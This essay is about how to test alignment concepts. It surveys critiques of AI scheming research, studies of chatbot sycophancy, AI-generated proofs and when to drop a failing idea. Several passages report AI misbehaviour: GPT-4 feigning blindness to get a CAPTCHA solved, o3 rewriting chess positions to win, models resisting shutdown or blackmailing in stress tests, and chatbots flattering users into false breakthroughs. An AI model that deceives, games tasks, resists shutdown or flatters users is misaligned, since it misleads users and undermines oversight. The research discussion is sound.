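In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists thought they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace, who hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded every interaction. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange and had no grammatical structure. A simpler explanation than language was that Nim kept making signs until food arrived.

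*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on AI scheming, which it defines as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, is repeating these mistakes. It criticizes researchers for relying on anecdotes, often testing no hypothesis against a control condition, lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results as if models had human intentions.

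In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, and these may just have been mistakes.

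Another suggestion is to rerun some experiments, such as those in which models resist shutdown, with a harmless story. Suppose researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and mentioned that another was better. If it wavered as often as in the shutdown experiment, the shutdown result would mainly show how models handle conflicting instructions. A researcher who believes that models resist shutdown to protect themselves should be willing to predict how the two results will differ.

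A researcher who had worked on four of the criticized papers agreed with much of this but thought controls matter more for some purposes than others. Researchers need controls to show how likely a model is to misbehave, because they can produce almost any behavior by asking for it. A single example may be enough to show that a model is capable of something, if the behavior is too sophisticated to be an accident. A single failure is also enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. The blackmail experiment that Summerfield and colleagues criticize as contrived was of this last kind, and the researchers who ran it had openly presented it as a stress test.

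The same researcher rejected the complaint about human-sounding language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who does not acquire the wishes of a gangster by playing one. The researcher replied that the comparison supports talking about the character's wishes, and that the character matters because it is what users normally deal with. This is a good reply as long as people say which character they mean and don't expect it to behave the same way in a different context.

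The comparison with apes also has limits, which Summerfield and colleagues partly accept. AI systems are improving so quickly that a study with every possible control may come out too late to be useful. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) likewise asks for experiments that test hypotheses and separate what models can do from what they tend to do, but still finds the existing results concerning. Terrace's work showed that the other psychologists had not worked out what they would have seen if the apes were only asking for food, but it did not show that they had imagined the signs.

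### How to write the test

Suppose a researcher thinks that agents that choose actions by predicting and scoring the results will find a new route when their usual one is blocked, and that other agents won't. This is a narrow version of the idea that searching for good results is what makes a system goal-directed.

The researcher first needs a plausible rival idea. Here, one rival might be that agents find new routes if they have practiced in many different mazes, regardless of how they choose their actions. If the researcher can't think of a rival, a colleague who dislikes the original idea probably can.

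The researcher should choose cases on which the two ideas disagree. For example, the researcher could build ten small agents, five that predict and score results but have practiced in only one maze, and five that do neither but have practiced in many. The first idea implies that only the agents that predict and score results will find a new route, and the rival implies that only the other five will. If the agents that predict results had also practiced in more mazes, both ideas would imply the same outcome, and the experiment could not show which was right.

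The researcher should then write down what will count as finding a new route (say, reaching the exit within 200 moves in at least half of the attempts) and how many forecasts must be correct for the idea to pass. To see how much this number matters, suppose a right idea forecasts each case correctly 80% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. Suppose also that the idea has a 14% chance of being right before the test, as in the earlier example of an idea that felt clear in a field where only 5% of ideas are right.

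| Correct forecasts needed, out of 10 | Right ideas that pass | Wrong ideas that pass | Chance that an idea is right if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 17% | 45% |
| 8 | 68% | 5% | 66% |
| 9 | 38% | 1% | 85% |

If the researcher requires an idea to succeed in seven of the ten cases, an idea that passes is still more likely to be wrong than right, but requiring nine would reject most of the right ideas. Twenty cases would be better than ten, though not if they are near copies of one another.

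The note should also state any assumption about where the idea applies, as Yudkowsky recommended. The researcher can send the note to a colleague before running anything, so that nobody can adjust it later. If the idea fails and the researcher changes it to fit the results, the ten agents become cases the new version was built for, and the researcher needs new agents to test it.

A definition needs a slightly different test, because it is checked against people's judgments. To test a definition of "optimizer", the researcher can ask a few colleagues who haven't seen it to list systems that clearly are optimizers and systems that clearly are not. The researcher then applies the definition to every system listed. It helps if some of the colleagues work outside AI, since they may think of systems that AI researchers would miss, such as the liver. Systems the colleagues disagree about should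 not count for or against the definition.

### Claims that cannot yet be tested this way

Some of the most important claims in alignment concern dangerous systems that researchers can study only through stand-ins. One is that a system might behave well only until it could take control. Researchers can test weaker models in a simulated world where taking control seems possible, but to judge whether the result applies to the more dangerous systems, they need the same concepts they were trying to test. The auditing results are a reason for caution, since tools that worked after one kind of training often failed after another, even though all the models came from the same base model.

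Researchers also can't yet test the claim that a concept will be necessary for solving alignment. Two people who disagree about whether agency is necessary may predict the same results for every experiment of the next five years. Researchers could still make smaller predictions, for example that a certain definition will let another group prove a result it has been unable to prove.

Other claims concern what we should want. People may disagree about whether to call a system corrigible if its reports never give developers a reason to correct it. Experiments can show how such a system behaves. But if people agree about its behavior and still disagree about the word, no further case will settle the question, and they will have to decide what they need the concept for.

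## Using AI models to develop and criticise ideas

The earlier checks take time, and several need another person. A researcher can now ask an AI model to look for gaps in a mechanism, restate a definition or think of new cases, and get an answer within minutes. But many researchers also develop their ideas in conversation with a chatbot, and these conversations can make a confused idea seem clear as easily as they can expose the confusion.

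### How a chatbot can make an idea seem clearer

Suppose the researcher who divides AI systems into "steering" and "supporting" parts describes the framework to a chatbot. The chatbot restates it in prose that is easier to read than the researcher's notes. When the researcher mentions that a system's memory sometimes steers, the chatbot suggests the term "latent steering component". When the researcher asks whether this settles the difficulty, the chatbot says it does. After ten minutes, the researcher still can't say in advance which parts will steer. Fluent prose, a new label and agreement can each make an idea more convincing without improving it, and colleagues rarely provide all three so quickly.

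Polished prose can also hide which parts of an argument are difficult. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that the hard parts of a human proof usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. A model that polishes the text may remove these traces along with the typos, making routine and difficult steps look equally easy. When checking one's own idea, it helps to keep a copy of the draft from before the model edited it, because the clumsiest sentence may well be the one that covers a gap.

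### People who thought they had made a breakthrough

The LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025) wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* for the growing number of people who wrongly believe they have made a scientific discovery with a chatbot's help. Typically, the person has never published in the field, and the chatbot has agreed over a long conversation that the breakthrough is real. The theory has new terminology, often with words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". The chatbot may even have told the person that their skepticism shows the idea is valid, much as conspiracy theorists count doubt as support.

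LessWrong's moderators had seen enough of these posts to list a likely "LLM sycophancy trap" among their reasons for rejecting a post (sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user). eggsyntax made a "wild guess" that chatbots had increased the number of people with imaginary breakthroughs about tenfold.

The post recommends three steps. The first is to describe the work to a model that has never discussed it, with memory turned off, after deciding how much weight to give its answer. The post suggests asking, without revealing whose work it is, how valid and novel the project is and whether it is real research or a case of someone being fooled. The second step is to state a precise hypothesis, register its predictions publicly and run an experiment. The third, taken only after the first two, is to ask other people for feedback, using the shortest and clearest description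 possible. The post advises against taking a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade the person that the criticism is wrong.

A reader objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis or an experiment. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would decide they were exceptions. Deconfusion is often an exception, so people doing it can easily use this excuse, but they can still make predictions about new cases.

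One person commented that they had read the post while working on a project of this kind. They recognized several of the warning signs and felt crushed and humiliated, but half-convinced themselves that the warning did not apply because the chatbot had only organized their reasoning, not produced it. They kept working with a constant sense of dread. The experts they wrote to never replied, so they decided to prepare the work for peer review, where someone would have to honestly try to evaluate it. They also warned that posts like this could discourage people whose ideas are sensible.

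Many alignment researchers would probably say that chatbots only help them organize their thoughts. Even this help can mislead them if the chatbot selects which examples they see.

### What agreement does to confidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show that a chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose someone is trying to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, and thinks "any three even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two" are equally likely. They mention the second rule, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example.

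The chatbot picked 8, 10, 12 because it fit what the person had said, and would have done so whichever rule was true. The example is therefore no evidence for the second rule, and neither are any more examples picked the same way. It would have been strong evidence if the chatbot had picked at random from the sequences that obey the true rule. With numbers up to 20, 1,000 sequences fit the first rule and only 8 fit the second, so a random pick would be 125 times as likely to be 8, 10, 12 under the second rule as under the first. The person would then be right to become more than 99% sure of the second rule.

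Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover such a rule in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the sequence 2, 4, 6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and saw a new sequence. The researchers varied the instructions to the chatbot.

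| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm whatever people thought. A fifth version, told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, had a discovery rate of 11.8%. So asking a chatbot to drop the compliments may not help much if it still chooses examples that suit the user.

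Most of the people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least learned that they didn't know it. The task was abstract, took about five minutes and had nothing at stake. Of the people who saw random sequences, 16% left before the final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming ones. These are reasons not to rely on the exact numbers, but the argument about examples doesn't depend on them. It applies directly to a researcher who asks a chatbot for systems that illustrate a new account of agency.

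Flattery affects confidence in other settings too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies of 1,604 people who considered personal conflicts, either imaginary or their own. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering models more and thought them less biased. Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that short conversations with agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, and that people rated the agreeable answers as better. A researcher who chooses a model by how helpful its feedback feels may therefore end up with the one that flatters them most.

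### Feeling that one has understood

A chatbot can make people overrate their understanding even without flattering them. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several ways of working with a model. People who used a standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but had learned the least. People who used a version that gave guided hints learned the most. Another version, which used what the researchers call future-self explanations, took more effort but brought people's sense of understanding closest to their actual understanding.

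Explanations that look excellent can also fail to teach. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a model wrote explanations to help people learn a strategy, and AI judges rated the explanations. Even the highly rated ones gave learners no advantage over working alone. Short explanations by an expert that focused on the main rule did help learners who had started out better. These subgroup comparisons were exploratory, so they are only suggestive. But the AI judges' criteria didn't penalize explanations for being too complicated, which is a good reason not to ask one model whether another model's explanation of an idea is clear.

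In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that science as a whole could have this problem, with scientists producing more research but understanding less. Scientists hope to use AI to search the literature, suggest hypotheses, stand in for human participants, analyze data, and judge research. Messeri and Crockett think scientists will come to treat these tools as knowledgeable colleagues and be open to three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something because a tool predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help test. And they may think a tool is objective, although it reflects the views of its makers and those in its training data.

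The third illusion is perhaps the most serious in alignment. Models learn from public text, including years of forum posts about agency and corrigibility. A model's approval of an idea may feel like an outsider's opinion but partly reflect the essays that shaped the researcher's own views, so it is weaker evidence than an independent judge's approval would be.

Messeri and Crockett were warning about a risk, and drew on older psychology rather than experiments with scientists who use AI. One reply to such worries is that scientists were already producing more and understanding less without AI. The astronomer Hiranya Peiris, for instance, argued in 2026 that scientists under pressure to publish had been rewarded for poorly checked papers for decades, and that models have only exposed this. Even if that is true, models could still make the problem worse.

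The effect of AI tools depends on how people use them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about AI and mathematics, quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's remark that AI is "the best tool both for learning and not learning". The results of Eleftheriou and colleagues support this, since the guided hints and the standard answers both came from models.

### Proofs that nobody understands

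Models can nevertheless produce sound research-level mathematics. In the second round of First Proof, an independent test that Tao describes, mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The round tested four AI systems using models available in May 2026. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that an expert judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Models have since proved major theorems and found errors in experts' solutions.

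Tao asks what mathematicians should want once proofs like these are plentiful. Solving as many problems as possible is an inadequate goal, because many of the solutions could be wrong. Computer verification catches wrong proofs, but a model might still produce a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who asked for it. A public database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so.

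So Tao adds further stages. Someone has to explain the proof clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it and use it in their own work, and eventually it has to join the standard theory that students learn. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on all of them. AI could make that measure unreliable by making proofs much easier to produce than the rest. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. A proof that no human can explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

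Some mathematicians and AI researchers disagree with this attitude. Levent Doğan asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* replies that it doesn't assume this, and only asks mathematicians to wait for the explanation before accepting a result. Scott Armstrong thinks people will still understand proofs, but some weeks after they appear instead of beforehand. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind welcomes useful mathematical truths whether or not we can understand them.

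Nguyen's position is reasonable for a theorem that engineers need, because a proof checker can establish that the theorem is true. It is harder to defend for deconfusion, because a model's account of corrigibility leaves people as confused as before if nobody can use or explain it. Future AI systems might use such an account to do alignment research themselves, but somebody would then have to decide whether to trust the results.

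### Judging work that has no checker

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Alignment research includes both kinds. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. But the methods were scored on public benchmarks, and no benchmark can test whether a definition of agency captures what matters.

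People have begun to measure how well models judge arguments that nobody can check this way. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects positions on topics such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, along with objections to them. Experts rated each objection, on the theory that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion.

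One position in the collection is an argument meant to derive what someone ought to do from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The problem is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. An obvious objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". It sounds right but misses the problem, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9.

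Models have improved a lot since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines a larger version of this test with two others. One measures whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A. The other consists of questions about decision theory, and the best model already answers 98% of them correctly. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

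According to Epoch AI, the score for judging arguments is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree, even ideal ratings would score only about 85. One careful researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could get a very high score by sharing Cooper's mistakes. These tests can show that a model is approaching the level of a good human reviewer, but not whether good human reviewers are right about agency.

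Models seem to be weaker at judging what is worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so the model's figure could easily be off by ten points.

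### A procedure for using a model as a critic

A researcher can use these results to get better criticism from a model, although the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

The researcher should begin by asking a model for cases without describing the idea, so that the model can't choose cases to suit it. To test a definition of "optimizer", for example, they could ask for thirty varied systems that people might or might not call optimizers, including some from biology and economics, and then apply the definition to each one themselves. The evidence for this step is fairly good, since people who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. But the model's thirty systems are not a random sample and may leave out the awkward ones.

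The researcher should then describe the idea in a fresh session with memory turned off. This prevents the model from adapting its answer to earlier conversations, but the direct evidence for this step is a few people's experience. A reader of eggsyntax's post tried the recommended prompt on their own essay, which argued that aging extends lifespan and which they considered rather cranky. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, even when the reader used a new account. GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. Newer models have replaced all three, but the differences suggest that asking more than one model is worthwhile.

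In that session, the researcher should present the idea as a stranger's. They can do this without lying by asking for an assessment of "this definition" and leaving out who wrote it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that a remark like "I believe the answer is X" got models to agree with wrong answers 64% of the time on average. Those questions had known answers, and models are probably at least as easy to sway when there is no known answer. When asking for feedback on their own grant application, one of the post's readers told models that they were involved in reviewing grants and didn't mention that the application was theirs. This seemed to produce better feedback, though the reader had tried it only a handful of times.

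The researcher should next ask a model for the strongest objection, and for a specific system that the definition classifies wrongly. In the experiment with number sequences, people whose chatbot contradicted them became less confident. They also found the rule more often than users of the ordinary chatbot, though this difference was small enough that it may not be reliable. The objection could be as plausible and as wrong as the one about Aunt Dahlia, so the researcher should restate it in their own words and decide whether it is correct before asking any model for a reply. To find out whether the idea is new, the researcher should ask who has proposed something similar rather than "Is this novel?", because models tend to answer yes to that question.

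A model can find something to criticise and something to praise in almost any idea, so the researcher needs to know whether its verdict depends on the idea's quality. When Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked four models to review 200 articles already published in good journals, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every one, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only minor revisions to most. The team had another model add a deliberate error to each article, and most of the reviews missed it.

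The researcher can run the same test by preparing a flawed version. Suppose their definition calls a system goal-directed if it maximizes a utility function that the researcher specified in advance. The flawed version says "some utility function" instead, so even a rock meets it. The two versions should otherwise match in length and style, because style may affect the verdict. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a fairly small model gave top ratings to 29% of worthless model-written objections, but to only 10% of worthless human-written ones. The selection of objections favored model-written ones that AI judges were likely to overrate, which may explain part of the difference.

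If the flawed version gets an equally good review, the praise for the real one is not evidence that it is sound. Suppose a definition has a 14% chance of being sound before the review, and the model approves of 80% of sound definitions. If the model also approves of 60% of flawed definitions, its approval raises the chance only to 18%. If it approves of just 10% of them, the chance rises to 57%. The researcher can roughly estimate how often the model approves of flawed definitions by writing ten flawed versions and submitting each in a new session. The estimate will probably be too low, because planted flaws, like planted behaviors, may be easier to find.

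The researcher should decide what each result will mean before reading any reviews, because someone who has spent months on an idea will find it easy to explain away a bad one. A reader of eggsyntax's post objected that it is better to engage with a model's arguments than to decide in advance how much its verdict will count, but a researcher can do both.

After the criticism, the researcher can apply Tao's rule by closing the chat and explaining the idea to a colleague, including the best objection and the answer to it. A researcher who has to reopen the chat to remember why the objection fails has not understood the answer yet.

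## Deciding what to do with an idea that fails a check

A researcher whose idea fails a check has learned that they don't yet understand it as well as they thought. The idea may still be their best lead, so they have to decide separately whether to rely on it and whether to keep working on it.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In 1977, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means spending time developing it, which a scientist can do without believing it. According to *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021), Laudan based acceptance on how well a research tradition solves problems now, and pursuit on how quickly it is getting better at solving them. So a weak tradition that is improving fast may deserve pursuit but not acceptance, and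 the reverse may be true of a successful one that has stopped improving.

Laudan thought it rational to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress. Von Eckardt (1990) criticized this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Lichtenstein thinks the importance of the questions and the quality of the method matter too. The rule is also hard to apply to a new alignment concept, which usually has no record of solved problems from which to calculate a rate.

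In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) instead weigh what a line of research might teach against the resources it would take. Analogies and rules of thumb are poor reasons to accept an idea but can be good enough reasons to try it. Two incompatible ideas can both be worth pursuing. Some projects are worthwhile whichever way they turn out. The search for the Higgs boson was one, because physicists would also have learned a great deal from ruling the particle out.

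This approach goes back to Charles Peirce, who compared taking up a hypothesis to putting a case on a court's list for trial. According to the philosopher Nyrup, Peirce thought it mattered much more that a hypothesis would be easy to refute if false than that it was likely to be true. Suppose a researcher could spend ten weeks testing either one idea with a 20% chance of being right, or ten unrelated ideas that take a week each and have a 5% chance. The ten ideas give a 40% chance of finding at least one that is right, so they are the better use of the time, though it would still be a mistake to accept any of them before testing it. Peirce did not think every idea deserved a test, and would not have spared the time for someone who claimed to turn lead into gold.

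Showing that an idea is not worth pursuing is much harder than showing that it is false. Ylikoski points out that people who judge an idea's promise are judging a future version that nobody can describe yet, at some unspecified date. He suspects that scientists mostly choose problems they have the skills and resources to work on, and talk about future understanding when they need to justify the choice. Choosing work this way is reasonable, but researchers who call an idea promising should check that they don't just mean they know what to do next.

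### Understanding that comes before words

Someone may fail the explanation check, as Faraday might have, because they understand something they can't yet put into words. Albert Einstein said he rarely thought in words and might try to put a thought into words afterwards. Karlsson's *When is it better to think without words?* describes how the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, working on an infinite series, pictured a ribbon that was thicker where the important terms might be. These reports come from people who turned out to be right, and we seldom hear about wordless ideas that failed.

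There is also some evidence that having to explain one's thinking can interfere with it. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) gave 86 students six insight problems, in which the obvious approach fails and the solution tends to come suddenly. In one, students had to explain how a dealer knows that a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." is a fake. (Nobody alive then could have known to count the years back from Christ.) After two minutes on each problem, some students stopped to write down how they had been trying to solve it, while others worked on a crossword. Those who wrote about their approach solved 35.6% of the problems, compared with 45.8% for those who did the crossword.

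A second experiment, with 123 students, added a group that worked without interruption, to test whether the crossword had helped by giving students a rest. The uninterrupted group solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for those who wrote, so the writing seems to have hurt performance.

In two more experiments, students thought aloud as they worked. In the last one, among students who got no hint, thinking aloud lowered success on insight problems by 35 percentage points but made a difference of less than 2 points on problems they could solve step by step. Other students got a hint to try a different approach if they got stuck. Among them, thinking aloud lowered success by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on the others, perhaps because the hint led them to treat every problem as an insight problem. However, Schooler and colleagues used only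 three insight problems here, chosen because they had shown the largest effect in the earlier experiments, so the 35-point drop is a poor guide to insight problems in general.

Later results conflict with those of the 1993 experiments. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, gave 80 students 32 problems and found that thinking aloud harmed performance on insight problems no more than on others. The effect depended on whether a problem was spatial. Students who thought aloud did worse on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. In the 1993 experiments, the step-by-step problems were mostly verbal, while at least two of the three insight problems were largely spatial.

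Ball, Marsh and colleagues (2015) list several failed replications in *When Distraction Helps* and call this a "decline effect", in which a striking result shrinks as more people test it. Their own experiment gave 96 people seven and a half minutes for each problem. Halfway through that time, people who thought aloud were well behind those who worked silently, but by the end they had solved 56% of the problems and the silent group had solved 53%. Ball and colleagues suggest that studies with generous time limits may miss the effect of thinking aloud.

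The more recent *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reports a large effect with a ten-minute limit, which counts against that suggestion. Each of 120 students tried one puzzle. On the insight puzzle, 13% of those who talked succeeded, compared with 57% of those who stayed silent. Talking helped on an arithmetic puzzle, which 80% of those who talked solved, compared with 30% of those who didn't. But there was only one puzzle of each kind, and the insight puzzle involved rearranging a stick figure of a deer, so talking may have interfered with spatial thinking rather than with insight. The students also had to explain their procedure, which may change how people think more than saying their thoughts aloud does.

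All these experiments interfered with people who were still looking for an answer, so they don't show that explaining an idea damages it once someone has it. They are a reason to delay the explanation check, but not to skip it. A researcher trying to repair an idea might work on it quietly for a few days before writing anything out.

Researchers who can't yet put an idea into words can still test it on new cases. If it keeps giving correct answers that a rival idea doesn't, they probably understand something real and should keep trying to explain it. If they can neither explain the idea nor use it to predict anything, their only evidence that they understand it is the feeling that they do.

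### How a failing idea can last for ever

Laudan and several colleagues listed claims about how scientists behave, taken from Kuhn and the philosopher Imre Lakatos, so that historians could test them. According to Kuhn, scientists may leave a difficulty unresolved for years and blame their own lack of skill rather than their assumptions. Lakatos held that they ignore difficulties as long as their assumptions keep predicting new phenomena. Whether or not scientists really do this, a researcher can sensibly be patient with an idea that has problems, provided it also keeps producing successful new predictions.

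Patience without such a condition is dangerous partly because a bad idea can eventually pass by chance. Suppose a researcher revises an idea after every failure and tests it again on ten new yes-or-no cases, requiring eight correct forecasts. If each version is no better than a coin toss, it has about a 5% chance of passing. After thirteen rounds, it is more likely than not that at least one version has passed. A colleague who hears only about the round that passed will think the evidence for the idea is stronger than it is.

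### MIRI's reversal in 2020

MIRI's experience shows how hard it can be to interpret a decision to stop. In 2017 it began a research push, which it described in the same 2018 update that explained deconfusion. Soares was most excited about the search for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed".

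Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts on it. They stopped largely because progress seemed too slow, given how soon very capable AI might arrive, and they left open whether the theory was false. Soares did not know whether to blame how they had done the work, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and many at MIRI still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to different experiments.

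Outsiders learned that the people who knew the project best had lost confidence in it after more than three years, but little else, because MIRI kept most of this research private by default. Anyone with a similar idea couldn't find out which parts had failed or whether a different attempt might work. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the progress reported in 2019 had been real but slow, or had only felt like progress. The announcement mentions no result that MIRI had agreed in advance would end the project, though MIRI may have had one privately. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gave a milder account, reporting that there had been less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling the work back.

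The outcome of the projects begun in 2017 does not show that deconfusion in general had failed. Those projects relied more on hands-on programming than MIRI's earlier work, and MIRI was running other research alongside them. In the same announcement, MIRI named two conceptual projects as its most interesting public work that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames give an account of agency that does not take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

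Before the decision, many of MIRI's researchers had moved to quieter places during the pandemic and lived and worked together. They reported getting feedback sooner, running more decisive experiments and changing direction more often, and the decision to stop was the biggest change of direction. Perhaps they would have stopped earlier if they had worked that way from the start.

### Repair, narrow, park or drop

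When an idea fails a check, a researcher should stop relying on it and warn anyone building on it. They then have four options, and it helps to choose among them with a colleague who has no stake in the idea. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested on alignment concepts.

Researchers should repair an idea that fails a check if the failure points to a particular step in their explanation and changing that step leads to a new prediction that could turn out wrong. A change that only explains away the failed cases does not repair the idea.

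Researchers should narrow the idea if it works for some cases but fails for others and they can describe the boundary using something they could have measured before the test. They then have to ask whether the narrower idea is still useful for the original purpose.

If the next useful test is impossible for now, or researchers couldn't learn enough from it to justify the effort, they should set the idea aside. They should also write down what would make them return to it and when they will review it for the last time, because without that note, setting the idea aside is just a way to avoid dropping it.

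Researchers should drop an idea if it does no better than its rival or than common sense, if it needs another exception after each test, or if they can't name any result that would make them give it up. This is less of a loss than it feels because, as Peirce noted, refuting a hypothesis clears the way for others.

Before starting a repair, the researcher should write down how much time or how many attempts they will allow, what result they need, and what they will do if they don't get it. This stopping condition sets a deadline, which people lack when they judge an idea only by its promise.

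Researchers can choose the limit by estimating how quickly their chance of success will fall. Peirce expected work on a hypothesis to bring diminishing returns, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the idea has a 30% chance of being repairable and, if it is, each month of work has a 40% chance of repairing it. The first month then has a 12% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the idea is beyond repair, so the chance falls to about 8% in the second month and 5% in the third. If another project has a 6% chance each month of producing something equally valuable, the researchers should stop after two months. They won't know the real numbers, but they will probably guess more honestly before starting than after two months of failure.

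### A worked example

One idea discussed earlier was that agents which choose actions by predicting and scoring the results will find a new route when their usual one is blocked. The researcher can easily explain how this would work. When the usual route is blocked, the agent predicts that this route no longer leads to the exit and gives it a lower score. Another route now has the highest score, so the agent takes it. The idea passes the explanation check because the researcher can answer questions about every step.

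The idea then fails on new cases. The researcher builds the ten small agents from the earlier test. All five that don't predict and score stay stuck, as forecast, but only one of the five that do finds a new route. Six of the ten forecasts are correct, but the researcher had required eight. The rival idea, that practice in many mazes is what matters, does worse, with four correct forecasts.

The researcher examines the four agents that failed unexpectedly and finds that they kept predicting an open passage where the barrier stood. Each had practiced in a single maze and never learned to revise its map. The explanation had assumed that an agent's predictions would change when its route was blocked. It is a good candidate for repair because the failure points to that one step. The new version applies only to agents whose predictions change after they run into a barrier. The researcher can measure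 this change before seeing whether an agent escapes.

They write down the stopping condition and send it to a colleague. They will build ten new agents that all predict and score, and five of these will also revise their predictions. They will spend at most four weeks on this work. If fewer than eight forecasts are correct, they will not try to repair the general claim again.

Allowing one more round is reasonable. If predictions from a correct idea have an 80% chance of being right in each case, the idea will miss the target of eight in about 32% of rounds, but in two rounds in a row only about 10% of the time. An idea that predicts no better than a coin toss has about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the two rounds.

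Suppose seven forecasts are correct this time. The five agents that don't revise their predictions stay stuck, but only two of the other five get out. Seven is fewer than the eight required in the note, so the researcher gives up on repairing the general claim.

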